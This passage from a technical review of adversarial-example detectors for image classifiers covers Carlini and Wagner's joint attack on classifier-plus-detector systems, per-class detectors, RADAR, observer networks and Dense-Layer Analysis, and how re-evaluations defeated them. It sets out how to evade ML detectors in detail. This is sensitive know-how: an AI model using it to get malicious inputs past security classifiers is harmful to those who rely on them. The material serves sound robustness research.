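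They did not try this detector on MNIST, because its design depends on a residual network and such networks overfit MNIST badly.

### The outlier class needs no special attack

An attacker who has the parameters of a classifier with an outlier class can use the C&W attack on it unchanged. The attack lowers f, the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit, and the non-target logits include the outlier class's.

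Suppose a classifier has three ordinary classes and an outlier class, with logits (2, 5, 1, 6) for some image. It rejects the image because the outlier class has the highest logit. If an attacker wants class 1, f starts at 6 − 2 = 4, and gradient descent lowers the outlier logit while raising class 1's. Once the outlier logit drops below 5, class 2 has the highest competing logit, so gradient descent lowers that one instead. With κ = 0, f reaches zero only when class 1's logit has caught up with both.

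The C&W attack moves images away from the outlier class, unlike FGSM, and can change every pixel at every step, unlike JSMA. It succeeded on 100% of images.

### Turning two networks into one classifier

A separate detector takes more work to attack because the attacker has to control two outputs, the classifier's and the detector's. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a function G that behaves like a single classifier with N+1 classes, a case they had already solved.

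Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) the detector's single logit. The detector's probability is p_adv = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z_D)), so Z_D is positive when the detector considers the image more likely adversarial than clean, and negative otherwise. G keeps the N class logits as they are and needs one more score, which should be the highest of all when Z_D is positive and should fall below the best class logit when Z_D is negative. Multiplying the best class logit by 1 + Z_D does this:

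G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z_F(x)ᵢ

For example, a classifier with logits (2, 5, 1) picks class 2. If the detector's logit is 0.4 (p_adv ≈ 0.60), the fourth score is 1.4 × 5 = 7, so G's scores are (2, 5, 1, 7) and it picks the adversarial class. If the detector's logit is −0.4 (p_adv ≈ 0.40), the fourth score is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so G's scores are (2, 5, 1, 3) and it picks class 2, like the classifier.

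The attacker can now run the C&W attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. With class 1 as the target and the detector's logit at 0.4, f is 7 − 2 = 5, and the attack lowers the fourth score first. When the detector's logit has fallen to −0.4, f is 5 − 2 = 3, and class 2 now has the highest score. If the attack then reaches logits of (6, 4, 1) with the detector still at −0.4, the fourth score is 3.6 and class 1 is the highest of the four. The attack has then succeeded, because the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image.

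The construction works only if the largest class logit is positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not state. If the logits were (−5, −2, −4), a detector logit of 0.4 would give a fourth score of 1.4 × (−2) = −2.8, which is below −2, so G would accept an image that the detector flags. A detector logit of −0.4 would give a fourth score of −1.2, so G would reject an image that the detector accepts. This is a small problem in practice because an attacker can make the largest logit positive by adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding Z_D to the largest logit, instead of multiplying, would also give the right answer whatever that logit's sign.

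The parameter κ sets how far the target must lead, and therefore how safely the image passes the detector. When the target class has the highest class logit, Zₜ, the fourth score trails it by −Z_D · Zₜ. With Zₜ = 5 and κ = 2, the attack must bring Z_D to −0.4 or lower. A larger κ therefore yields images that fool both the classifier and the detector by a wider margin, which helps when the attacker does not know the detector exactly.

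The same approach works on a detector that takes the classifier's activations as input. The detector's logit still depends on the pixels through the classifier's early layers, so an attacker can backpropagate through those layers to get the logit's gradient with respect to the image.

When Carlini and Wagner presented the work at the AISec workshop in 2017, they described the attack more simply as minimizing d(x, x′) + L(x′) + M(x′), where d is the distance from the original image, L is the classifier's loss and M is the detector's loss. They concluded that attacks should compute gradients through the full defense. Gong and colleagues had computed them through the detector alone in their second round. The dynamic adversary of Metzen and colleagues used both networks, but it kept only the signs of the gradients and gave each network a fixed weight. G keeps the size of the gradients, and f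 focuses on whichever score is currently furthest above the target.

### Why the loss has to be nearly linear

Carlini and Wagner built G from logits to keep it mostly linear. As in their original attack, they did this because a single value of c, the weight of f relative to distance, has to work throughout the optimization.

Using the detector's probability would have made that nearly impossible. If the detector is sure that an image is adversarial and its logit is 10, p_adv is 0.99995 and changes by about 0.000045 per unit of the logit. At the threshold, where the logit is 0, it changes by 0.25 per unit, about 5,500 times as fast. A c large enough to start changing the image would be far too large near the threshold, and the attack would no longer keep the distance small. In G, each unit of Z_D changes the fourth score by the value of the largest class logit, whether Z_D is 10 or 0.

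Another of the ten defenses, proposed by Feinman and colleagues, leaves dropout on while the classifier is in use. Dropout switches off random units, so the classifier gives slightly different outputs each time it processes the same image. The defense rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a single combined function, as they had with the pixel detector. The attack failed, and the defense still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

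The attackers traced the failure to the defense's measure of variation. Because the defense computes this measure from probabilities, no value of c worked well. They instead fixed several random draws of dropout, which gave them several ordinary networks, and used the sum of those networks' C&W losses as the new loss. An image that all these networks assign to the target class will also produce outputs that vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

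The attacker had the same parameters and optimizer in both attempts. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they would have reported a fairly robust defense. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone has checked why it failed.

### Results with the detector's parameters

The attacks on the outlier class and the pixel detector succeeded on every image, and the attack on the activation detector evaded it completely. The table compares the mean size of the perturbations in these attacks with the mean size in attacks on the same classifier without a defense.

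| Defense | Dataset | Mean L2 without the defense | Mean L2 with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Detector reading pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Detector reading activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

The size of the perturbations matters as much as the success rate. The C&W attack has no fixed limit on this size, and an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a genuine picture of the target class, which a good detector should accept. A 100% success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the images changed, and here the changes were only slightly larger than before.

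The activation detector forced the largest relative increase in perturbation size, 34%, but the perturbation remained tiny. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over an image, this raises the change in each color value from about 0.8 to about 1.0 on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the resulting images from the originals. On MNIST, the equivalent change is 7% of the pixel range without a defense and 8% with either defense.

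They also attacked the first two defenses on CIFAR-10, where the mean perturbation grew by 8% for the outlier class and 24% for the pixel detector. They list no increase on either dataset for the batch test that Grosse and colleagues had proposed alongside the outlier class. That result counts against the argument behind both schemes. An attacker can apparently make the difference between adversarial images and training data too small for this test to detect without increasing the distortion, even though the two may well come from different distributions.

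These are averages, so they don't show how the difficulty varied between images. If the attacker had a strict budget, attacks on some images might now exceed it, but the increases are small enough that this would probably protect few images.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the least effective designs they tested were those that use a second network, or additional layers, to recognize attacks. They did not find this surprising, because if adversarial examples can fool one classifier, it makes sense that they can also fool a classifier and a detector. The function G makes this precise by treating the classifier and detector together as a single classifier with one more class.

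### Attacks without the detector's parameters

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether keeping the detector secret would protect the defender. They split the training data in half, and the attacker and defender each trained a defended model on a different half. The attacker then ran the C&W attack on its own model and submitted the resulting images to the defender's model.

Against the outlier class on MNIST, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean L2 change of 5.3. The reported results for the pixel detector were identical. Without any defense, the same attack also succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean change of 5.1, so the outlier class increased the distortion an attacker needed by only 4%.

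The fair comparison is with a transferred attack on an undefended model, since transfer itself takes a larger perturbation. Nearly all of the increase from 2.05 for a direct attack to 5.3 comes from the attacker not having the model, rather than from the defense. Keeping the whole model secret did still force the attacker to make larger changes on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner describe a change of 3.68, which they needed against the dropout defense, as close to what people can notice, so a person would probably notice a change of 5.3.

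Grosse and colleagues had obtained the opposite result from a similar test. In their MNIST experiments, transferred JSMA images fooled the outlier class at most 6.7% of the time, even though the attacker had all of the defender's training data. The main difference between the tests is the attack. JSMA stops as soon as the substitute model's label changes, so the image is barely across the substitute's boundary and may not cross the defender's. The C&W attack can use a large κ to push the image well past the substitute's boundary, which makes it likely to cross the defender's too.

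To test the detector that reads activations, Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker has the classifier but not the detector. This isolates what the detector adds and matches the suggestion by Metzen and colleagues that a system could keep the detector's output internal. Hiding the detector's parameters gave very little protection. Low-confidence adversarial examples made against one detector got past another, trained on different data, 84% of the time. High-confidence examples raised the success rate to 98% but required 28% more distortion. If that increase is relative to a mean distortion of 0.227, the new mean is about 0.29, and Carlini and Wagner still considered the images indistinguishable from the originals.

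### The reply from Grosse and colleagues

Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the abstract of the revised *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, but added that such attacks "require however more computational effort". They still report in the abstract itself that the outlier class either detects more than 80% of adversarial examples or increases the perturbation an attacker needs by over 150%.

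The C&W attack does require more computation than FGSM, since it may take many thousands of gradient steps where FGSM takes one. This could matter to an attacker who has to alter many images quickly, such as the frames of a live video, but someone who needs a single image can prepare it in advance. The attacker also doesn't have to write the attack code, because the web page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes* provides it under the BSD license, which lets anyone use it.

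It is also unclear whether the outlier class causes the extra computation, which comes from using C&W instead of FGSM. An attacker who wants small perturbations would already choose C&W against an undefended classifier. Showing that the defense makes attacks require more computation would mean comparing the running time of the same attack with and without the defense, but Carlini and Wagner compare only distortion for these defenses.

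### What they did not attack

Carlini and Wagner describe the detector of Metzen and colleagues as a network trained on adversarial examples made for the classifier, which is the version trained on fixed attacks. They did not test the hardened version, which Metzen and colleagues had trained against an attacker who follows the gradients of both the classifier and the detector, nor did they use the attack from that training. Carlini and Wagner therefore confirmed, with a better attack and a measured distortion, Metzen and colleagues' earlier finding that the ordinarily trained detector does not withstand an attacker who has its parameters.

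Other variants, including the NULL class of Hosseini and colleagues and SafetyNet, were also not among the ten schemes. In the AISec talk, Carlini and Wagner listed SafetyNet among fifteen recent papers and asked which of these defenses were robust, but they did not say whether SafetyNet was.

The hardened detector would probably not have done much better. Its accuracy of just over 70% was measured against a much cruder attack than C&W, and it is still an ordinary network, so an attacker can put it into G without any changes. But if hardening had left the detector with misleading gradients, the attack on G might have failed at first, as the first attack on the dropout defense did, and the attacker would have had to find another loss.

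If the classifier and detector are treated as a single classifier, hardening the detector is a form of adversarial training that applies only to class N+1. Adversarial training had helped ordinary classifiers but had not made them safe. A hardened detector might likewise keep some robustness to small perturbations, but only a strong attack on the hardened version could show how much.

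## One adversarially trained detector per class, and later retraining schemes

Metzen and colleagues hardened a single detector that had to tell clean images from altered ones across all classes. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, split the task among several detectors, one per class. Their dog detector, for example, only has to tell real dogs from other images altered to pass as dogs. The paper appeared at ICLR 2020 and was later retitled *GAT: Generative Adversarial Training for Adversarial Example Detection and Robust Classification*. Yin and colleagues also released their trained CIFAR-10 detectors, which allowed another group to attack the hardened networks themselves.

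### What each detector learns

With N classes, there are N detectors, h₁ to h_N. Each takes the pixels as input and outputs one score. A high score means that the image looks like a genuine member of the class, so the scale runs the opposite way to p_adv. Detector k has weights θₖ, and training looks for the weights that minimize

average over x outside class k of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in class k of [ L(hₖ(x), 1) ]

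L is the cross-entropy loss, with label 1 for "genuine" and 0 for "reject". For the dog detector, the first term uses images of other classes, such as cats and trucks. PGD searches within the budget for the perturbation that most raises an image's dog score, and the term penalizes the detector for the resulting score. The second term penalizes low scores on unaltered dog images. Ordinary gradient descent then updates the weights.

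Yin and colleagues derived this objective in three steps. They first required each perturbation to also make the classifier output class k, since only images given that class reach detector k. They then dropped this requirement. The maximum loss over all perturbations is at least as large as the maximum over those that meet the requirement, so the new loss is an upper bound on the old one, and lowering it also limits the old loss. Finally, they sorted the training images by their true labels instead of the classifier's outputs, because a classifier usually fits its training set almost perfectly.

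As a result, the classifier no longer appears in the objective. The attack used in training only has to raise one detector's score, whereas the attack that Metzen and colleagues trained on balanced two gradients with the weight σ. The drawback is that each detector also learns to reject altered images that the classifier would never have assigned to its class.

### Why only one side is perturbed

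The method is called asymmetrical because it perturbs only images from outside the class. An attacker succeeds by getting a cat accepted as a dog, so the dog detector has to withstand altered cats. Altering a dog until the dog detector rejects it only causes a false alarm.

Yin and colleagues also had a theoretical reason. Their objective resembles that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. Here, the attack replaces the first network and moves images from outside class k toward that class. Without a limit on the perturbations, the altered images would in theory match the distribution of the real ones, and the detector could learn nothing from comparing them. The perturbation budget prevents this, so the detector's score still reflects how common an image is within its class. In tests on simple one-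 and two-dimensional data, the detectors' outputs recovered the densities that generated the data.

If the scores work this way on images, raising a class's score should make an image look more like that class. When Yin and colleagues altered noise to raise a detector's score, recognizable objects appeared. The same procedure on an adversarially trained classifier produced unrecognizable images with high scores, much like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

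### Two ways to use the detectors

The first system, which Yin and colleagues call integrated, keeps an ordinary classifier, which picks a class k. The system then uses only detector k and rejects the image if that detector's score is below a threshold.

The second system, the generative classifier, has no separate classifier. It assigns an image to the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below the threshold. An attacker has to make the score from a wrong class's detector exceed both the other detectors' scores and the threshold.

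Both systems need a lot of computing resources. Ten detectors take about ten times the memory of one classifier of the same architecture, and the generative classifier ran about ten times slower on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues estimated that training would take 2.7 times as long as ordinary adversarial training if all ten detectors fit on the hardware at once.

### What Yin and colleagues found

They trained detectors on MNIST with L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.5 and on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured each detector by its AUC, here the probability that a random clean image of the class scores higher than a random attacked image from outside it (0.5 is chance). At a budget of 0.3, all ten MNIST detectors had AUCs above 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs ranged from 0.96 for cars down to 0.79 for cats, so an attacked image of something else scored higher than a clean cat image about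 one time in five.

Longer attacks made little difference. The CIFAR-10 airplane detector scored 0.923 against the 40-step attack used in training and 0.920 against a 500-step attack. The AUC of a single dog detector, trained on a version of ImageNet with merged categories, stayed at about 0.97 with a budget of 0.02.

The step size in training mattered much more. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a detector trained on attacks with steps of 1.0 scored 0.997 against steps of 0.5 but only 0.885 against steps of 0.1. A detector trained with steps of 0.5 scored about 0.99 against both. Yin and colleagues think that large steps produce images that are essentially noise, so a detector can separate them from clean images without learning anything that helps against a finer attack. A high score against the training attack can therefore be misleading, even if that attack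 follows the detector's gradient.

To test the integrated system, they first tried Carlini and Wagner's combined function G. The optimization tended to get stuck, with the largest wrong-class logit repeatedly changing sign while the detectors kept rejecting the image. The multiplication in G probably caused this. If the detector's logit for "adversarial" is 10 and the largest class logit is 5, the extra score is 11 × 5 = 55. The attack can lower this score by shrinking the class logit to zero or below, where G stops working, without making the detector more likely to accept the image.

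Yin and colleagues replaced G with a two-stage loss. While the classifier gives the correct label, the attack tries to change that label. Once the label is wrong, the attack raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. This attack was much more effective, and they based their main results for the integrated system on it.

They also compared the generative system with the most robust defense that Carlini and Wagner had tested. At a false positive rate of 5%, fooling the system took an average L2 change of 5.65 on MNIST, compared with 3.68 for the older defense, and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1. They cautioned that these averages are imprecise because the smallest perturbation is hard to find. They had picked the best CIFAR-10 detectors by test-set performance, which makes those results somewhat optimistic.

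Yin and colleagues say their method gives a "performance guarantee" against attackers with a fixed perturbation budget, but this guarantee is unproven. It would hold only if PGD always found the worst perturbation, which running PGD cannot confirm for networks of this kind.

### The re-evaluation

In 2017 almost no defense came with a test against an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recent defenses to see whether these tests were good enough. They weakened all thirteen with well-known tools. They had expected the per-class detectors to hold up because "the authors seemed to have done everything right." The design was simple, and the original attack targeted the complete system.

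The flaw was in the loss that the attack maximized. In the integrated system, only the detector for the class that the classifier outputs can reject the image, but the original attack raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector already scored highest. Suppose the classifier labels an altered cat "dog", the dog detector's score is −6, the ship detector's is −1, and the threshold is −5. The attack would use its allowed perturbation to raise the ship detector's score, which doesn't affect the outcome, and the dog detector would still reject the image.

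The attack on the generative classifier had a similar problem. Its loss was the highest wrong-class score, regardless of the score for the correct class, so the attack could maximize the loss without changing the label. For example, if the cat detector gives 4 and the dog detector gives 1 for a picture of a cat, adding 2 to both scores increases the loss, but the image is still labeled a cat.

Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t before each attack. Against the integrated system, they raised the classifier's logit for t until it exceeded all the others by a small margin, then raised only detector t's score. Against the generative classifier, they raised detector t's score relative to the highest of the others until it was the highest, then raised it further to pass the threshold. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Targeting each class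 in turn also avoids the effort an untargeted attack can waste by drifting from one wrong class to another.

They attacked the released CIFAR-10 detectors with a perturbation budget of 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%. Robust accuracy is roughly the share of attacked images for which the system does not accept a wrong label.

| System | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
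|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The integrated system probably did worse because its classifier has no protection. An attacker can fool the classifier with a small part of the budget and use the rest against a single detector.

Even so, both systems kept some robustness. Another of the thirteen defenses ended with 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and detected nothing. It is a detector that checks how an image responds to random noise and how easily an attack can change its label. Tramèr and colleagues considered the remaining robustness of the per-class detectors real, though nobody has proved it. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The detectors are ordinary networks with no obvious source of misleading gradients, and raising their scores produces recognizable images, as in other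 robust models.

The generative classifier's robustness is real but may not be useful. It needed ten networks and could reject doubtful images, yet it withstood fewer attacks than a single adversarially trained network with no reject option. That network, from Madry and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 47% in Yin and colleagues' own test at the same budget. The generative classifier's 37% was measured with a different attack, but Tramèr and colleagues also judged it to be below what full adversarial training achieves.

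They suspected that the one-sided training was partly to blame. The dog detector learns to give altered cats a low score, but the cat detector never learns to keep giving them a high one. An attacker can therefore lower the correct detector's score as well as raise a wrong detector's score. They suggested perturbing the inputs to all the detectors, including the correct one. This might help, but it would remove the asymmetry that the comparison with generative networks depends on.

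### A separate cluster for adversarial images

The second scheme again adds a class, but represents each class as a cluster in the space of a network's last-layer outputs. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) plotted these outputs for several classifiers and detectors. They found that images attacked to look like a given class formed clusters that overlapped with the clean images of that class. A detector that measures distance to the clean images cannot separate overlapping groups, so the researchers trained a network to move the groups apart.

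Each class has a fixed center in the output space, and adversarial images have theirs at the origin. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest center, but rejects it if the distance to that center exceeds a threshold. Joe and colleagues set each class's threshold to reject 1% of its clean images. Classification and detection depend on the same distance, so an attacker has only one quantity to minimize.

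Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the current network with PGD, moving each image's output toward the nearest wrong center.
2. If an altered image gets within the threshold of a wrong class, label it adversarial.
3. If it does not, give it back its original label.
4. Update the network to move every image, clean or altered, closer to the center for its label. The loss averages successful attacks separately from everything else, so that a few of them still count when most attacks fail.

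Step 3 differs from the method of Grosse and colleagues, which put every altered training image in the outlier class whether or not the attack had worked. Here, failed attacks serve as ordinary adversarial training examples and teach the network to ignore small changes. The L-infinity budgets in training were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

Joe and colleagues ran PGD against the distance for 1,000 steps, tried several step sizes, and reported results for the most damaging one. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The column "No adversarial cluster" is for the same design with every altered image put back in its original class. The last two columns are for the adversarially trained classifier from Madry and colleagues and for TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy against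 robustness. Both reject images when their confidence is low.

| Dataset and budget | With adversarial cluster | No adversarial cluster | Madry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 51% | 85% | 94% | 95% |
| MNIST, L0 25 | 45% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 40% | 55% | 44% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 61% | 89% | 80% | 82% |
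| CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | 48% | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 50 | 72% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

At the budgets used in training, the adversarial cluster brings no gain over TRADES. It does better with larger budgets and other norms, where the adversarially trained classifiers mostly fail. This is plausible, since an image altered in an unfamiliar way may still land far from every class center. The 1% limit is also stricter than the 5% that Tramèr and colleagues allowed. But even at its best, the detector misses 40% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

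The ranking also depends on the threshold. Joe and colleagues used the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds, and averaged it over the classes. On CIFAR-10, the worst result was 0.32 for their detector, 0.37 for the classifier from Madry and colleagues, and 0.40 for TRADES. All three are below chance, so under the worst attacks the altered images tended to score as more genuine than the clean ones.

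The C&W attack exposed a larger weakness on MNIST, where it succeeded on 57% of images and PGD on 5%, with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a false positive rate of 2%. Both attacks succeeded on 17% of images against the version without an adversarial cluster, while against TRADES, PGD succeeded on 4% and C&W on 7%. PGD therefore had particular trouble with the full detector and missed many adversarial examples within the budget. The C&W attack had no such advantage on CIFAR-10, but an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, raised the success rate there from 58% to 68% at an L-infinity budget of 0.06 and a false positive rate of 5%.

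Joe and colleagues concluded that misleading gradients did not affect their results, because gradient-free attacks did no better than PGD and attacks with very large perturbations almost always succeeded. Those checks rule out the worst forms of gradient masking, but they do not explain why one gradient attack found eleven times as many adversarial examples as another with the same budget.

All these figures come from Joe and colleagues' own tests. Tramèr and colleagues point out that automated attack tools such as AutoAttack do not apply directly to defenses that detect adversarial examples, so an outside tester would have to design the attack by hand. The tester might start by targeting each wrong center in turn, because the attack used in training switches to whichever wrong center is nearest at each step, which can waste steps.

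### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper proposed RADAR (Robust Adversarial Detection via Adversarial Retraining) in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, first posted in April 2024 and published in the journal *Mathematics* that November. RADAR hardens the detector instead of the classifier, as Metzen and colleagues had done with dynamic adversary training in 2017, although Lapid and colleagues present this as a new paradigm. RADAR differs mainly in using a stronger attack and a full-sized image network as the detector.

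Like Gong and colleagues' detector, this one takes pixels as input. It has the architecture of an ordinary classifier with two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". The detector first trains for 20 epochs on clean images and PGD images made against the classifier alone. For another 20 epochs, it learns to distinguish clean images from images altered by an adaptive attack on both the frozen classifier and the current detector. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and each attack takes 100 steps.

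The adaptive attack is orthogonal projected gradient descent (OPGD), from the 2021 work on evading detectors. While the classifier is right, OPGD follows the classifier's gradient after removing the part that lies along the detector's gradient. Suppose that, for two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (3, −1) and that of the detector's loss is (0, 2). A step along (3, −1) would raise the classifier's loss but lower the detector's, because it darkens the second pixel. Removing the part along (0, 2) leaves (3, 0), which avoids lowering the detector's loss. Once the classifier is wrong, the roles are reversed. Selective PGD, a simpler attack from the same work, targets only a network that is not yet fooled and ignores the other.

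Lapid and colleagues tested six detector architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. Before retraining, the detectors caught every PGD image, but against the adaptive attacks most had an AUC close to 0. On ImageNet, the adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% to 99% of images at a false positive rate of 5%. After retraining, nearly every AUC was 0.98 or higher, and four of the six detectors stopped every attack on all three datasets. The detectors also worked with classifiers they had not been trained with, usually reaching an AUC of at least 0.99.

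At a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, they report a robust accuracy of nearly 100% for RADAR. In the same comparison, the detector ContraNet, which rebuilds the image from its predicted label and checks whether the result matches the original, reached about 90%, and three older detectors scored close to zero. For comparison, the generative classifier of Yin and colleagues kept 37% at that budget and false positive rate under a more careful attack than the one its designers had used.

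The results at other budgets cast serious doubt on these numbers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the adaptive attacks succeeded on between 0% and 17% of images, depending on the detector and the budget, and they generally succeeded less often as the budget grew. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because every image within 2/255 of the original is also within 16/255, and the attacker could submit the same image with the same result. The falling success rate therefore shows that the attack is missing adversarial examples that are known to exist. Lapid and colleagues interpret the trend as better detection of larger perturbations, which is true of the images their attack produces but not of all the images an attacker could choose.

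They also plotted the attacker's loss during the attack. Before retraining, the loss fell to zero within a few steps, but after retraining it leveled off at values orders of magnitude higher. They take this as evidence of robustness, but a detector with misleading gradients would produce the same plot.

The step size is one possible cause. Lapid and colleagues chose steps of 0.03 for a budget of about 0.063, so each step covers almost half the budget. Yin and colleagues had used the same proportion when their detector scored 0.997 against fairly coarse steps but 0.885 against fine ones. If the step size stayed the same in the tests at 8/255, one step would cover nearly the whole budget, and the attack could easily miss a small region of inputs that fool both networks. Attacking the trained detectors with much smaller steps would be an easy way to check this.

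Lapid and colleagues report no such test, and no attack that works without the detector's gradients, such as one using the substitute networks that defeated SafetyNet. Their outside comparisons concern other defenses, and the results for RADAR are their own. They acknowledge that training on L-infinity attacks may not protect against other norms and that small detectors may not be able to learn the task. They also acknowledge that the training takes a lot of computation, which is why they used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

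They also claim that RADAR avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy because the classifier never changes. But at the 5% false positive rate used in the tests, the system would still reject one clean image in twenty.

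## Detectors that read many layers, from image classifiers to language models

RADAR relied on harder training, while other researchers let the detector read more of the classifier's layers. Metzen and colleagues' detector took its input from a single layer, and the best layer depended on the attack. A detector that reads several layers might avoid that choice, and an attacker might find it harder to make them all look normal at once.

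### One observer after each block

Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, attached four detectors, called observers, to an 18-layer residual network, one after each of its four blocks. Each observer copies the design of the remaining part of the classifier and adds a layer with two outputs, "clean" and "adversarial". The first observer is therefore almost as deep as the classifier, while the last has only two fully connected layers. The observers train separately while the classifier stays frozen, and the system rejects an image if at least two of the four observers flag it.

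Across four attacks, the average detection rate was 92.74% on MNIST and 90.53% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | Observer 1 | Observer 2 | Observer 3 | Observer 4 | Vote of all four | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.0% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 0.06% |
| PGD | 69.5% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 0.02% |
| C&W | 65.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 80.1% | 85.0% | 0.03% |
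| DeepFool | 72.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 87.9% | 94.2% | 0.02% |

The last observer did best against every attack, although it is the smallest. This fits the idea that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. The vote did better still, so the observers did not all miss the same images.

Sivamani and colleagues report surprisingly low false positive rates. Carlini and Wagner's best version of Metzen and colleagues' detector flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Sivamani and colleagues report a slightly higher detection rate on C&W images with about a thousandth of the false positives, and nothing in their design obviously explains the difference. For FGSM and PGD, the large perturbations may have made detection easier. They used ε = 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

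Their test of whether all four observers are needed also has a problem. They describe a two-observer version that rejects an image only if both observers flag it, so the pair can never catch more than its weaker member. Yet on MNIST, where the first observer caught 91.2% of FGSM images, they report 98.5% for the first and fourth together. The figures would make sense if one observer's vote had been enough to reject an image, but then the test compares two different voting rules.

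These attacks were all fixed, and each set of observers was tested on the same attack it had trained on. Sivamani and colleagues wrote that using several observers makes the system harder to attack, but they did not test this.

### One network for all the dense layers

Dense-Layer Analysis combines the layers before making a decision. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, record the activations of all the classifier's dense (fully connected) layers, join them into one list, and feed it to a six-layer network called the alarm model. They took the idea from software testing for neural networks, which tracks the units an input activates. The training set includes an adversarial image only if it fools the classifier. They recommend training one alarm model per attack, though they also tried a combined one.

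The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). On MNIST, alarm models tested on their own attack scored at least 0.975. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 0.727 and 0.855, which is less impressive than it looks because a detector that flags every image scores 0.667 on a test set that is half adversarial. On C&W images from CIFAR-10, alarm models trained on different attacks averaged about 0.50, worse than flagging everything.

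On CIFAR-10, the alarm models on average flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of adversarial ones. If one input in a hundred were an attack, only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

Sperl and colleagues ran the control that both Gong and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues had left out. They added noise the same size as the adversarial perturbations to clean images, and checked whether the alarm model could still tell these images from attacks. Scores fell by at most about 10%, so the model was not simply reacting to noise. They also tried to train an alarm model to recognize the classifier's ordinary mistakes on clean images, but it failed. The activations therefore seem to contain something specific to these attacks.

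They then attacked the classifier and alarm model together, using Carlini and Wagner's published code for their joint attack. On MNIST the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but the mean L2 change was 62% larger than without the defense. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the mean change rose from 0.14 to 5.06. Spread evenly over an image, a change of 5.06 shifts every color value by about 23 steps on the 0–255 scale. In 2017, the same kind of attack had needed only 34% more distortion to evade Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, so a 36-fold increase would have made Dense-Layer Analysis by far the strongest detector of its kind.

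### The re-evaluation

Most of the increase came from the attack. Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues obtained the code and the trained models from the designers and attacked the models on CIFAR-10 with the two methods that RADAR later trained and tested against: orthogonal PGD and the simpler selective PGD. Each attack had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the success rates.

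| Attack | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Selective | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |

The original evaluation implied a success rate of no more than 13% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 8/255, the detector would have missed most of the attacks even if it were set to reject half of all clean images. Sperl and colleagues checked the adversarial images and confirmed the result.

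Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the failure of some attacks to what they call perturbation waste. An attack that minimizes a weighted sum of the classifier's and detector's losses can use up its perturbation budget pushing the detector's output further toward "clean" while the classifier still labels the image correctly.

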